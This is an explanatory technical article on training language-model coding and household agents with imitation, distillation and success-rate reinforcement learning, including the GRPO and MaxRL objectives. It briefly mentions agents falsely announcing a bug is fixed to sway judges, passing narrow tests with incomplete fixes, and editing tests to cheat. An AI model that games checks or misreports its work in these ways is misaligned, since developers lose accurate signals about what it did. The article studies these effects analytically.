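# Reinforcement learning from task outcomes for language-model agents: success-rate rewards versus plausibility rewards

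## Agents, trajectories and three kinds of training signal

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. Developers usually start from a model that already writes fluent text and follows instructions, and train it further on the kind of task they want done. One way to do that is reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable.

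A training signal can measure how likely the agent's work is, judged against good examples, how convincing someone finds it, or whether the task got done. These measures often agree, and then the choice between them depends mostly on which takes the fewest resources. They disagree when work looks finished but isn't. An agent can easily produce such work, because it can write "the bug is fixed" whether or not that is true.

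### A policy in a loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, and the software running it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, this makes the model a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions.

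When a chatbot answers a single question, it receives one prompt and gives one response, which gets one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a decision problem with a single step. But an agent's outputs can change files, databases or web pages, and the results shape its next output.

The history h is the task description and every output and response so far, and a is the agent's next output. The policy is π(a | h). The model generates this output one token at a time, so π(a | h) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A turn is one output and the environment's response to it, and a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for every output and the environment's probability for every response. Training changes only the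 policy's probabilities.

### A bug to repair

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent on 7,249 repair tasks. Their paper, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, prints one of these tasks in full. The task concerns DeepChem, an open-source Python library that stores large datasets in pieces called shards. A user reported that after trimming one row from a ten-row dataset with `set_shard`, `get_shape` still gave ten rows. The agent receives this report, a copy of the code, shell commands, an editor, search functions and a `submit` command that ends the session. Afterwards, a test that the agent has never seen repeats the trimming and checks that nine rows remain. The reward for success is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise.

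The developers' fix adds one line, but finding where to put it takes longer than writing it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at repair tasks of this type and counted 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per attempt. Golubev and colleagues capped their agent at 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. The following invented attempt at the DeepChem bug takes 30 turns, most of which are omitted.

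| Turn | Agent's output | Environment's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for `get_shape` | A list of files and line numbers |
| 5 | Writes and runs a script that repeats the user's steps | Ten rows, as the user reported |
| 11 | Opens `get_shape` | Code that looks up shapes in a saved table |
| 16 | Opens `set_shard` | Code that writes new data but never updates the table |
| 22 | Edits `set_shard` so that it also records the new shape of X, the input data | Confirmation of the edit |
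| 27 | Reruns the script, printing only the shape of X | Nine rows |
| 30 | Writes that the bug is fixed, and submits | End of session |

The hidden test checks both X and the labels, y. The saved table still lists ten rows for y, so the test fails and the reward is 0.

The agent never saw the full state of its environment, which includes every file and every running process. It saw only the output of the commands it chose to run. Researchers call such an environment partially observable. Customer-service tasks can be partially observable too. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent can reach the company's database only through tool calls, and it cannot read the instructions that define the simulated customer's goals.

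Under partial observability, the agent must use some of its turns to gather information. Opening `get_shape` at turn 11 fixed nothing, but the later turns depended on it. The agent also has to rely on the history in place of the state, and the history can omit the fact that decides the outcome. The printout at turn 27, for example, would have been the same whether y was right or wrong.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

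An agent that attempts the same bug twice will probably do something different the second time. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real repair tasks. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. Some variation remained even when the researchers set the software to always pick the most probable token.

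So success at a task is a probability. The pass rate, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. Two further quantities describe k attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.6 and k = 4, all four attempts fail with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, so pass@4 is about 0.97. All four succeed with probability 0.6⁴, so pass^4 is about 0.13. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, regard pass@k as suitable for work like programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. For customer service they wanted a measure of consistency, since each customer gets only one attempt.

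These formulas hold for a single task, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, states the pass^k formula that way. They can fail when applied to an average over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, with two sets of tools. With one set, its average pass rate was 34.4%. If every task had exactly that pass rate, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. An agent with an average pass rate of 60% may therefore be unreliable on every task, or it may reliably solve three tasks in five and fail the rest.

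Evaluators cannot observe p directly, so they run the agent n times and count the successes, c. They usually estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k of these runs that contain only successes, and pass@k as the share that contain at least one success. An agent with p = 0.1 fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures do not show that a task is beyond it. Pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current policy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it neither predicts nor bounds what the agent can do after more training.

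### Scoring one attempt by likelihood, by judgement and by result

Return to the failed attempt at the DeepChem bug, and suppose a developer wants to know whether training should encourage it.

One option is to score the trajectory by how likely it is under example data. Supervised fine-tuning, further training that raises the likelihood of given examples, produces a model that assigns a probability to each of the agent's 30 outputs. Most would score well, because the agent reproduced the error, found the code, edited it, reran its script and submitted, which is close to the routine that Golubev and colleagues recommend in their agent's instructions. The mistake hardly affects the score, because a correct patch would differ from this one by a few lines in a record of many thousands of tokens.

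But a long trajectory can be very unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly likely. If each output had probability one half, thirty in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model compared before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The original model assigned the trained model's individual commands nearly the same likelihood as its own, with a mean negative log-likelihood of 12.20 against 10.25 (lower means more likely). But over whole successful trajectories, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 in favour of the trained one. These results are not fully comparable, because the larger figure also counts the reasoning that the model writes before each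 command. Still, they suggest that a series of individually ordinary steps can form a trajectory that the original model would almost never produce.

A judge gives another kind of score, based on inspecting the work. The judge can be a person, a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) or a language model instructed to grade. For code, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes methods that run the patched program from methods that assess the patch without running it. A judge of the DeepChem attempt would see a short patch in the right function, a script that prints nine rows and a confident closing statement, and it might well overlook that y is missing.

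The success check ignores all of this. It runs the program, gets ten rows for y where there should be nine, and returns 0.

Such disagreements happen in practice. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read an agent's trajectory and patch and answer yes or no to whether the patch was correct. The score was the relative probability of "yes". The model wrongly answered yes for one failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its attention was highest on the agent's own remarks, including that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to why a model gives an answer.

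The signals can also disagree in the other direction. A clumsy, unexplained patch that rebuilds the whole table on every call would pass the DeepChem test but might put off a judge. The user expected correct shapes for four arrays, but the test checks only two, X and y. An agent that fixed those and left the other two wrong would get the full reward, though a careful judge could object.

"Plausibility reward" is a descriptive label for any reward that measures how likely or how convincing an output is, as opposed to its measured result. It has two forms. One is the approval of a judge. The other, the reference-likelihood reward, needs a known good answer, and Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare several versions of it. The model writes out some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference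 answer, or the logarithm of that probability:

reward = log π(reference answer | question, reasoning)

This formula does not use the model's own answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied questions with a single response, but if applied to the DeepChem bug, their method would measure how probable the developers' one-line fix had become after the agent's investigation. The agent found the right function, so that probability may have risen a good deal, and the attempt could earn a respectable reward even though its patch does not work.

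### From preferences to tasks

Developers adopted these signals at different times. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between pairs of short clips, and from 2019 researchers applied the method to language models. Lambert traces this work through OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human comparisons of its answers, to ChatGPT, which used nearly the same recipe. Researchers then turned to mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer, unlike a preference. Training on checked answers got its current name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", from Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, and became famous with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Work on multi-turn tasks had begun by early 2024 and grew quickly in 2025. Attempts also grew longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens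 for a typical answer in the preference era, up to 30,000 or more for a hard mathematics problem, and between 100,000 and a million for an agent's attempt, which takes 10 to 100 turns or more. In most cases, the agent still receives a single number as its reward at the end of the attempt.

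## Training an agent by likelihood: imitating demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. Developers collect trajectories from an expert, usually a larger model, and train the agent to write what the expert wrote. The expert can be the agent itself, if developers keep only its successful attempts. In robotics, the same method is called behaviour cloning.

### From a demonstration to a gradient

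Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, trained a coding agent by SFT alone. They ran Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, on about 32,000 repair tasks, with at most 100 turns per attempt. After removing some trajectories in which the model had cheated, for instance by editing the tests, they kept 14,100 that passed every test. They also kept 4,000 failed trajectories in which Qwen3-Coder had at least found the right file, and training on these as well raised the agent's score by 1.2 points.

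For training, each trajectory becomes one long text. Call its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Let m_t be 1 if the expert wrote token t and 0 if it came from anywhere else, and let M be the number of tokens the expert wrote. The cross-entropy loss is

loss = −(1/M) Σ_t m_t log π(y_t | all earlier tokens)

The zeros in m form the mask. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) leaves tool outputs out of the loss in this way, so the model isn't trained to predict what programs will print. The masked tokens stay in the history, so the agent still learns what to do after reading an output such as "nine rows".

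Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient step on the loss raises the score of the expert's token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The increase is proportional to 0.1 if the model gave the expert's token a probability of 0.9, and to 0.8 if it gave 0.2. Unlikely expert tokens therefore change the model more than likely ones, but the calculation does not use the result of the attempt.

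Every expert token also has the same weight in the loss. Suppose an expert solves the DeepChem bug in 6,000 tokens, 20 of which record the new shape of y. Those 20 determine whether the hidden test passes, but they make up only 0.3% of the terms in the loss, and each counts no more than a token in "Let me look at this file." Levine argues in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that nothing in a likelihood objective rewards success. A right answer becomes more likely than a wrong one only because people wrote fewer wrong answers in the training data.

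Developers can use a success check to choose trajectories, as Tao and colleagues did, but the check accepts or rejects whole attempts. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that every response in an accepted attempt becomes a training target, and that a successful attempt usually contains some missteps. Tao and colleagues therefore extended the mask to expert outputs that had triggered an error message, except when the error came from reproducing the bug or running tests. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These gains are no bigger than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of a single agent, but they look real because two further comparisons, which left out another training refinement, showed gains of 2.4 and 3.0 points.

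### Situations the expert never reached

During SFT, the agent always continues a history that the expert produced, but when it works alone, it continues its own. Suppose it misreads the code and edits the wrong function. If the expert rarely makes this mistake, the demonstrations contain few examples of how to notice and undo it. The agent's next output is then more likely to be wrong too, and the history drifts further from the training data.

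Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Their expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their students were two coding models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already trained on its trajectories. They collected 50 attempts per model on ten repair tasks, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and computed the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own attempts stayed very low. The students' histories therefore diverge from the expert's, but this measurement doesn't show how many tasks the students fail as a result.

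If each step carries a 1% chance of an error from which the agent never recovers, the agent gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.1% per step, the probability is about 90%. An agent can achieve this improvement by making a tenth as many errors, or by making just as many and repairing nine out of ten. Expert demonstrations are a poor source for learning repair because good experts seldom have to do it.

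### The quadratic bound

The classic analysis comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations in the expert's trajectories. Then

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make an error, and the other from the number of later steps a single error can spoil. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and an error loses that step and every later one, it loses on average about 5 steps out of 100 but about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because on some problems the loss does grow this fast.

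For most language-model agents, however, the quadratic bound is too pessimistic. If the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, one error can lower the total reward by at most 1, however early it comes, so the same reasoning gives Tε instead of T²ε. On long tasks, even this bound can allow for certain failure, as it does when ε is 1% and T is 100.

### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation. The trained policy then acts on its own, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. These labels join the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds (roughly uT, with u as defined below),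 one of the policies satisfies

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T when a wrong action can ruin everything that follows, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation. DAgger also needs an expert available in every round, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a neural network's loss generally isn't.

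The original version of DAgger collects only the expert's next action. No one continues the attempt from that action, so there is no finished attempt to check for success. Lauffer and colleagues adapted the method for coding agents by having the student start the task and the expert take over at a random turn and work to the end. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and masked the student's turns, so that the model learned from the expert's recovery but not from the student's earlier mistakes.

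Their 32-billion-parameter student began at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 ordinary expert trajectories raised it to 36.0%, and training instead on 2,000 of those plus 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%. The four-point advantage could partly be luck, for the reason given above. Masking the student's turns from the loss seems to have mattered more, since the result was only 31.8% when those turns were included.

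In the same experiments, 3.6% of the data came from attempts that passed the tests even though the agent had got stuck along the way, repeating an action or reading files for twenty turns in a row. Leaving these attempts in cut the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Because every token is weighted equally, a long loop has more influence on the model than the much shorter edit that fixes the bug.

### Can imitation avoid the problem?

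Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the classic analysis blames imitation for a weakness of the older loss functions. Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. The logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, adds up to the log-probability of everything the expert did in a trajectory, and so fits the distribution of whole trajectories. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

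expert's expected reward − agent's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of expert trajectories. The formula does not include T.

The proof considers the chance that agent and expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory. Until their first disagreement they are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and the proof doesn't have to account separately for the mismatch between their situations. This is consistent with the 37% figure, because that calculation held the error rate per step fixed as the task grew longer. But longer trajectories contain more examples to learn from, and in Foster and colleagues' setting the error rate per step can fall about as fast as the number of steps rises.

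The result depends on several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer, as a single outcome reward does.
- The complexity of the policies must not grow with T. Using the same weights at every step, as language models do, helps here.
- If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n, although with an outcome reward it still doesn't depend on T.

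For a model with billions of parameters, log |Π| is so large that the bound gives no useful number, only a claim about how error scales. Foster and colleagues tested this claim by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not significantly widen the gap between the two. The gap did widen on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert becoming more complex as the sequences grow. They also prove that, under their conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general, though such a method can do better in particular cases, such as when the expert's first move is intricate and hard to copy but its second move easily corrects any mistake.

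The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because developers often use SFT to copy a strong model into a weaker one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no policy in the class matches the expert. They measure error as a distance between distributions over whole sequences. In the worst case, a policy trained on any objective that sums per-token losses can have an error larger than the best available policy's by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. This includes the objectives used in DAgger-style training. Other methods avoid this growth in principle, but the known ones are impractical to compute. The drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured fits this explanation, but too few demonstrations could also explain it.

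### Letting a teacher score the student's own attempts

Distillation trains a small student model to match a larger or better-trained teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trajectory and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. *TurnOPD* (2026) describes a line of work that treats the comparison as a reward for every token:

reward for y_t = log π_teacher(y_t | history) − log π_student(y_t | history)

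Maximising this reward over the student's own trajectories minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Suppose the student has checked only X and now begins a sentence announcing that the bug is fixed. If the student gave the first word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is about −3.2, and training makes that word less likely in that situation. Like DAgger, the method corrects the student where it actually goes wrong. But the reward still measures likelihood, so a teacher that would also have omitted y gives the announcement a good score even though the hidden test fails.

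*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, using a student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion. In the paper's own variant, the teacher writes a full alternative to each of the student's turns, and the student trains on these alternatives with a cross-entropy loss. The environment never executes the alternatives, so they don't change the student's trajectory. The other results in the table come from *TCOD* (2026), an earlier paper whose set-up Sun and colleagues followed.

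| Tasks completed | Seen | Unseen | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| SFT | 32.1% | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7% | 60.5% | 10.7% |
| Step-level variant | 84.3% | 82.1% | 10.7% |
| Teacher | 85.7% | 76.9% | 6.6% |

On-policy distillation completed about twice as many tasks as SFT in every column. Each column covers only 121 to 140 tasks, so the student's small leads over its teacher mean little, but the gap to SFT is far too wide to be noise. The teacher had learned these tasks by reinforcement learning, so some of what the student gained from likelihoods came indirectly from the success check used to train the teacher.

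The teacher's scores also become less reliable as an attempt goes on. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned progressively lower probability to the student's tokens at later turns. They take this to mean that the student's errors had led to histories unfamiliar to the teacher too. They therefore had the teacher take some of the turns, nearly all at first and none by the last fifth of training. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average success rate across ALFWorld and two other environments rose from 16.1% to 19.9%.

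When Li and colleagues instead kept the teacher's share of turns constant, raising that share from a quarter to three quarters increased the student's average score for partial progress from 34.4 to 35.9 but reduced the proportion of tasks it completed from 16.1% to 14.8%. The differences are small. They attribute this to the student learning to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but getting too little practice at recovering on its own.

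### What imitation does well

A 30-turn demonstration gives SFT a target for each of its thousands of tokens, while an outcome reward provides only one number. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give this as the reason SFT can often learn from relatively little data. In an arithmetic example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student that receives only an outcome reward learns that "21" was the wrong answer, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or made a mistake in the arithmetic.

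Imitation also teaches form well. A tool call must follow an exact syntax or the software rejects it, and every demonstration repeats that syntax dozens of times. The agent seems to learn the working routine almost as quickly. Early in Tao and colleagues' training, the agent had not reproduced the bug in 39% of failed attempts. These failures disappeared after the first of four passes through the data. Towards the end, most of the remaining failures were edits in the wrong place and fixes that didn't work.

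This makes SFT a natural first stage for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce successes that occur. If an agent completes a task 8% of the time, close to the ALFWorld student's rate before SFT, eight attempts will all fail about half the time. At 32%, close to the student's rate after SFT, all eight will fail about one time in twenty. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses this order for a coding agent, with five passes of SFT followed by a stage in which the agent explores on its own for up to 150 turns per attempt.

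## Training an agent by success rate

Reinforcement learning from task outcomes adjusts the model's weights to raise the pass rate p, using a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes and 0 for each that fails. We can't differentiate p directly because it depends on shell output and test results, which have no derivative. The policy gradient avoids this problem by using only the rewards and the model's own probabilities.

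### The policy gradient

Let τ be a trajectory, P(τ) its probability and R(τ) its outcome reward. A task's pass rate is the total probability of the trajectories that succeed:

p = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ)

Training needs ∇p, the gradient of p, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises p fastest. Changing the weights alters P(τ) but not R(τ), since a given patch passes the hidden test or fails it no matter which model wrote it. So ∇p = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P(τ). Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory, but ∇P(τ) equals P(τ) ∇log P(τ), which turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy generates. The environment's share of P(τ) doesn't depend on the weights, so only the agent's outputs remain, with one term for each turn:

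∇p = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t) ]

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from this formula to train agents that shop on a simulated website, search for answers and do household tasks.

The term ∇log π(a_t | h_t) is the change to the weights that makes output a_t more likely after history h_t. SFT uses the same term, with an expert's output in place of the agent's. The sum covers every turn, and R(τ) multiplies the whole sum, so the search at turn 1 gets the same credit as the edit at turn 22. E is the average over attempts by the current policy, so the agent trains on the situations it reaches, as in DAgger, but without needing an expert.

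The simplest estimate of this average is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It runs N attempts and averages R(τ) times the sum. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that it also ignores failed attempts. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps with both problems. A baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt itself leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever the weights are, which makes the average of ∇log P(τ) zero. With a baseline of 0.25, a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, so training makes failed attempts less likely.

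### One training step

Suppose the agent attempts the DeepChem bug eight times, the group size that Xi and colleagues use, and the hidden test passes twice. The training software now converts the eight rewards into advantages. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm from 2017, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward from the history. More recent methods avoid the extra network by comparing the attempts in a group with each other:

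- Leave-one-out subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.
- MaxRL (maximum likelihood reinforcement learning), from 2026, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by that same average.

For a success in this group, leave-one-out subtracts 1/7, because one of the other seven attempts succeeded, and gives 0.86. For a failure it subtracts 2/7 and gives −0.29. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.25, and divides by its standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. MaxRL subtracts the average and divides by it, which gives 3 and −1. The table also includes a group with one success and a group with seven.

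| Successes out of 8 | Leave-one-out (success, failure) | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00, −0.14 | +2.65, −0.38 | +7.00, −1.00 |
| 2 | +0.86, −0.29 | +1.73, −0.58 | +3.00, −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14, −1.00 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.14, −1.00 |

Within each row, the ratio of the success figure to the failure figure is the same under every rule (3 to 1 for two successes). For any single task, the rules therefore change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change, which determines how much each task counts relative to the others. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

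The update then raises or lowers the log-probability of every token the agent wrote, in proportion to the advantage of its attempt. But the estimate holds only near the policy that produced the attempts, and developers often make several updates from one batch. PPO limits how far each token can move. Let w be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and A the advantage. PPO maximises, for each token,

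min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice, and the token started with probability 0.50. If the attempt succeeded, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability passes 0.60, and if the attempt failed, once it drops below 0.40. A token that started at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, so rare choices can gain very little probability from one batch. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If a token from a successful attempt has fallen to 0.30, the formula leaves its gradient in place, and the update can raise it again.

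Leave-one-out, GRPO and MaxRL can all use this clipping. In on-policy training, developers make one update per batch and then discard the batch, so w is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Some recipes also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model.

### Average p or average log p

Leave-one-out gives an unbiased estimate of ∇p, so it raises the average pass rate over the training tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation or the average changes the objective, because the divisor depends on how often the agent succeeds at the task. In each case the expected gradient for a task is ∇p times a weight. With large groups, the weights are:

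| What training maximises | Weight | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p (leave-one-out) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO's objective | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of log p (MaxRL's target) | 1/p | 2 | 100 | 1 |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that GRPO without clipping maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative is the weight in the table. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reach nearly the same result. They also find that sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them maximises something close to log p.

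Raising one task's pass rate p from 1% to 2% adds as much to the average of p as raising another's from 50% to 51%. But the first change adds 0.69 to the sum of log p, while the second adds only 0.02. That sum is the logarithm of the product of all the pass rates, which is the chance of solving every task with one attempt at each. A single pass rate near zero makes the product near zero, so maximising log p focuses training on the tasks the agent is worst at.

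A developer who wants reliability may instead prefer to emphasise tasks the agent already solves most of the time. Maximising the average of pass^8, the chance that eight attempts all succeed, would give a task with success rate p a weight of 8p⁷, which is about 7.5 at p = 0.99, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and almost zero at p = 0.01. GRPO gives extra weight to tasks with success rates near either 0 or 1, which is why a lone failure among eight attempts gets −2.65 in the earlier table.

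Log p is the log-likelihood of success, and it doesn't depend on any example text. Many different trajectories can repair the DeepChem bug, and p is the sum of their probabilities. SFT and reference-likelihood rewards, by contrast, depend on the probability of one given text. An agent can pass the hidden test a quarter of the time even though any particular trajectory of several thousand tokens, including the expert's, is extremely unlikely. Training on log p would reinforce a working patch even if it looks nothing like the developers' own, but not a patch that matches theirs except that it omits y.

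### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the two objectives are related. The logarithm has the series

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking the gradient of each term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

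Ordinary success-rate training keeps only the pass@1 term. The terms with larger k matter most when the success rate p is small, because pass@k then keeps rising noticeably as k grows.

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the gradient of log p is the average gradient over successful trajectories:

∇log p = E[ ∇log P(τ) | τ succeeds ]

By the chain rule, ∇log p is ∇p divided by the success rate p. R(τ) is 1 if attempt τ succeeds and 0 otherwise, so p is the average of R(τ). By the policy gradient theorem, ∇p is the average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ). Dividing ∇p by p therefore gives the average of ∇log P(τ) over only the successful attempts. This means that fine-tuning an agent on its own fresh successes follows the gradient of log p, provided every task has equal weight regardless of how many of its attempts succeeded.

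This suggests a small change to REINFORCE, which adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, N. MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead. It then subtracts the average gradient of all N attempts to reduce noise, which produces the advantages of +3 and −1 above. If no attempt succeeds, it makes no update for that task.

Because of those missing updates, MaxRL doesn't quite follow the gradient of log p. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N attempts per task, its expected update equals the pass@k series cut off after N − 1 terms, so adding attempts changes the objective as well as reducing noise. At p = 0.01, MaxRL's weight is 6.8 with groups of eight and 72 with groups of 128, compared with 100 for log p. GRPO's weight also shrinks in small groups, to about 2.6 with eight attempts. *SERA* (2026) calls MaxRL's shortfall a systematic mismatch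 and compensates by giving more attempts to tasks with low pass rates.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train on the exact likelihood of the correct label. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from random weights, so it initially guessed right about one time in a thousand. REINFORCE made almost no progress, while MaxRL came close to exact likelihood training with at least 1,024 guesses per image.

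They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to find paths through mazes, and SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Both runs used 128 attempts per task. The table below includes PKPO, a method that maximises pass@16 directly.

| | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@128 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 42.4% | 29.3% | 45.8% |
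| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.6% | 30.7% | 67.2% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.0% | 33.2% | 75.0% |

MaxRL beat PKPO even on pass@16, scoring 92.2% against 76.7% on mazes and 60.3% against 53.6% on GSM8K. MaxRL improved more slowly at first on GSM8K. GRPO and leave-one-out reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. In a separate maze experiment, MaxRL with four attempts per task did better than leave-one-out with 128.

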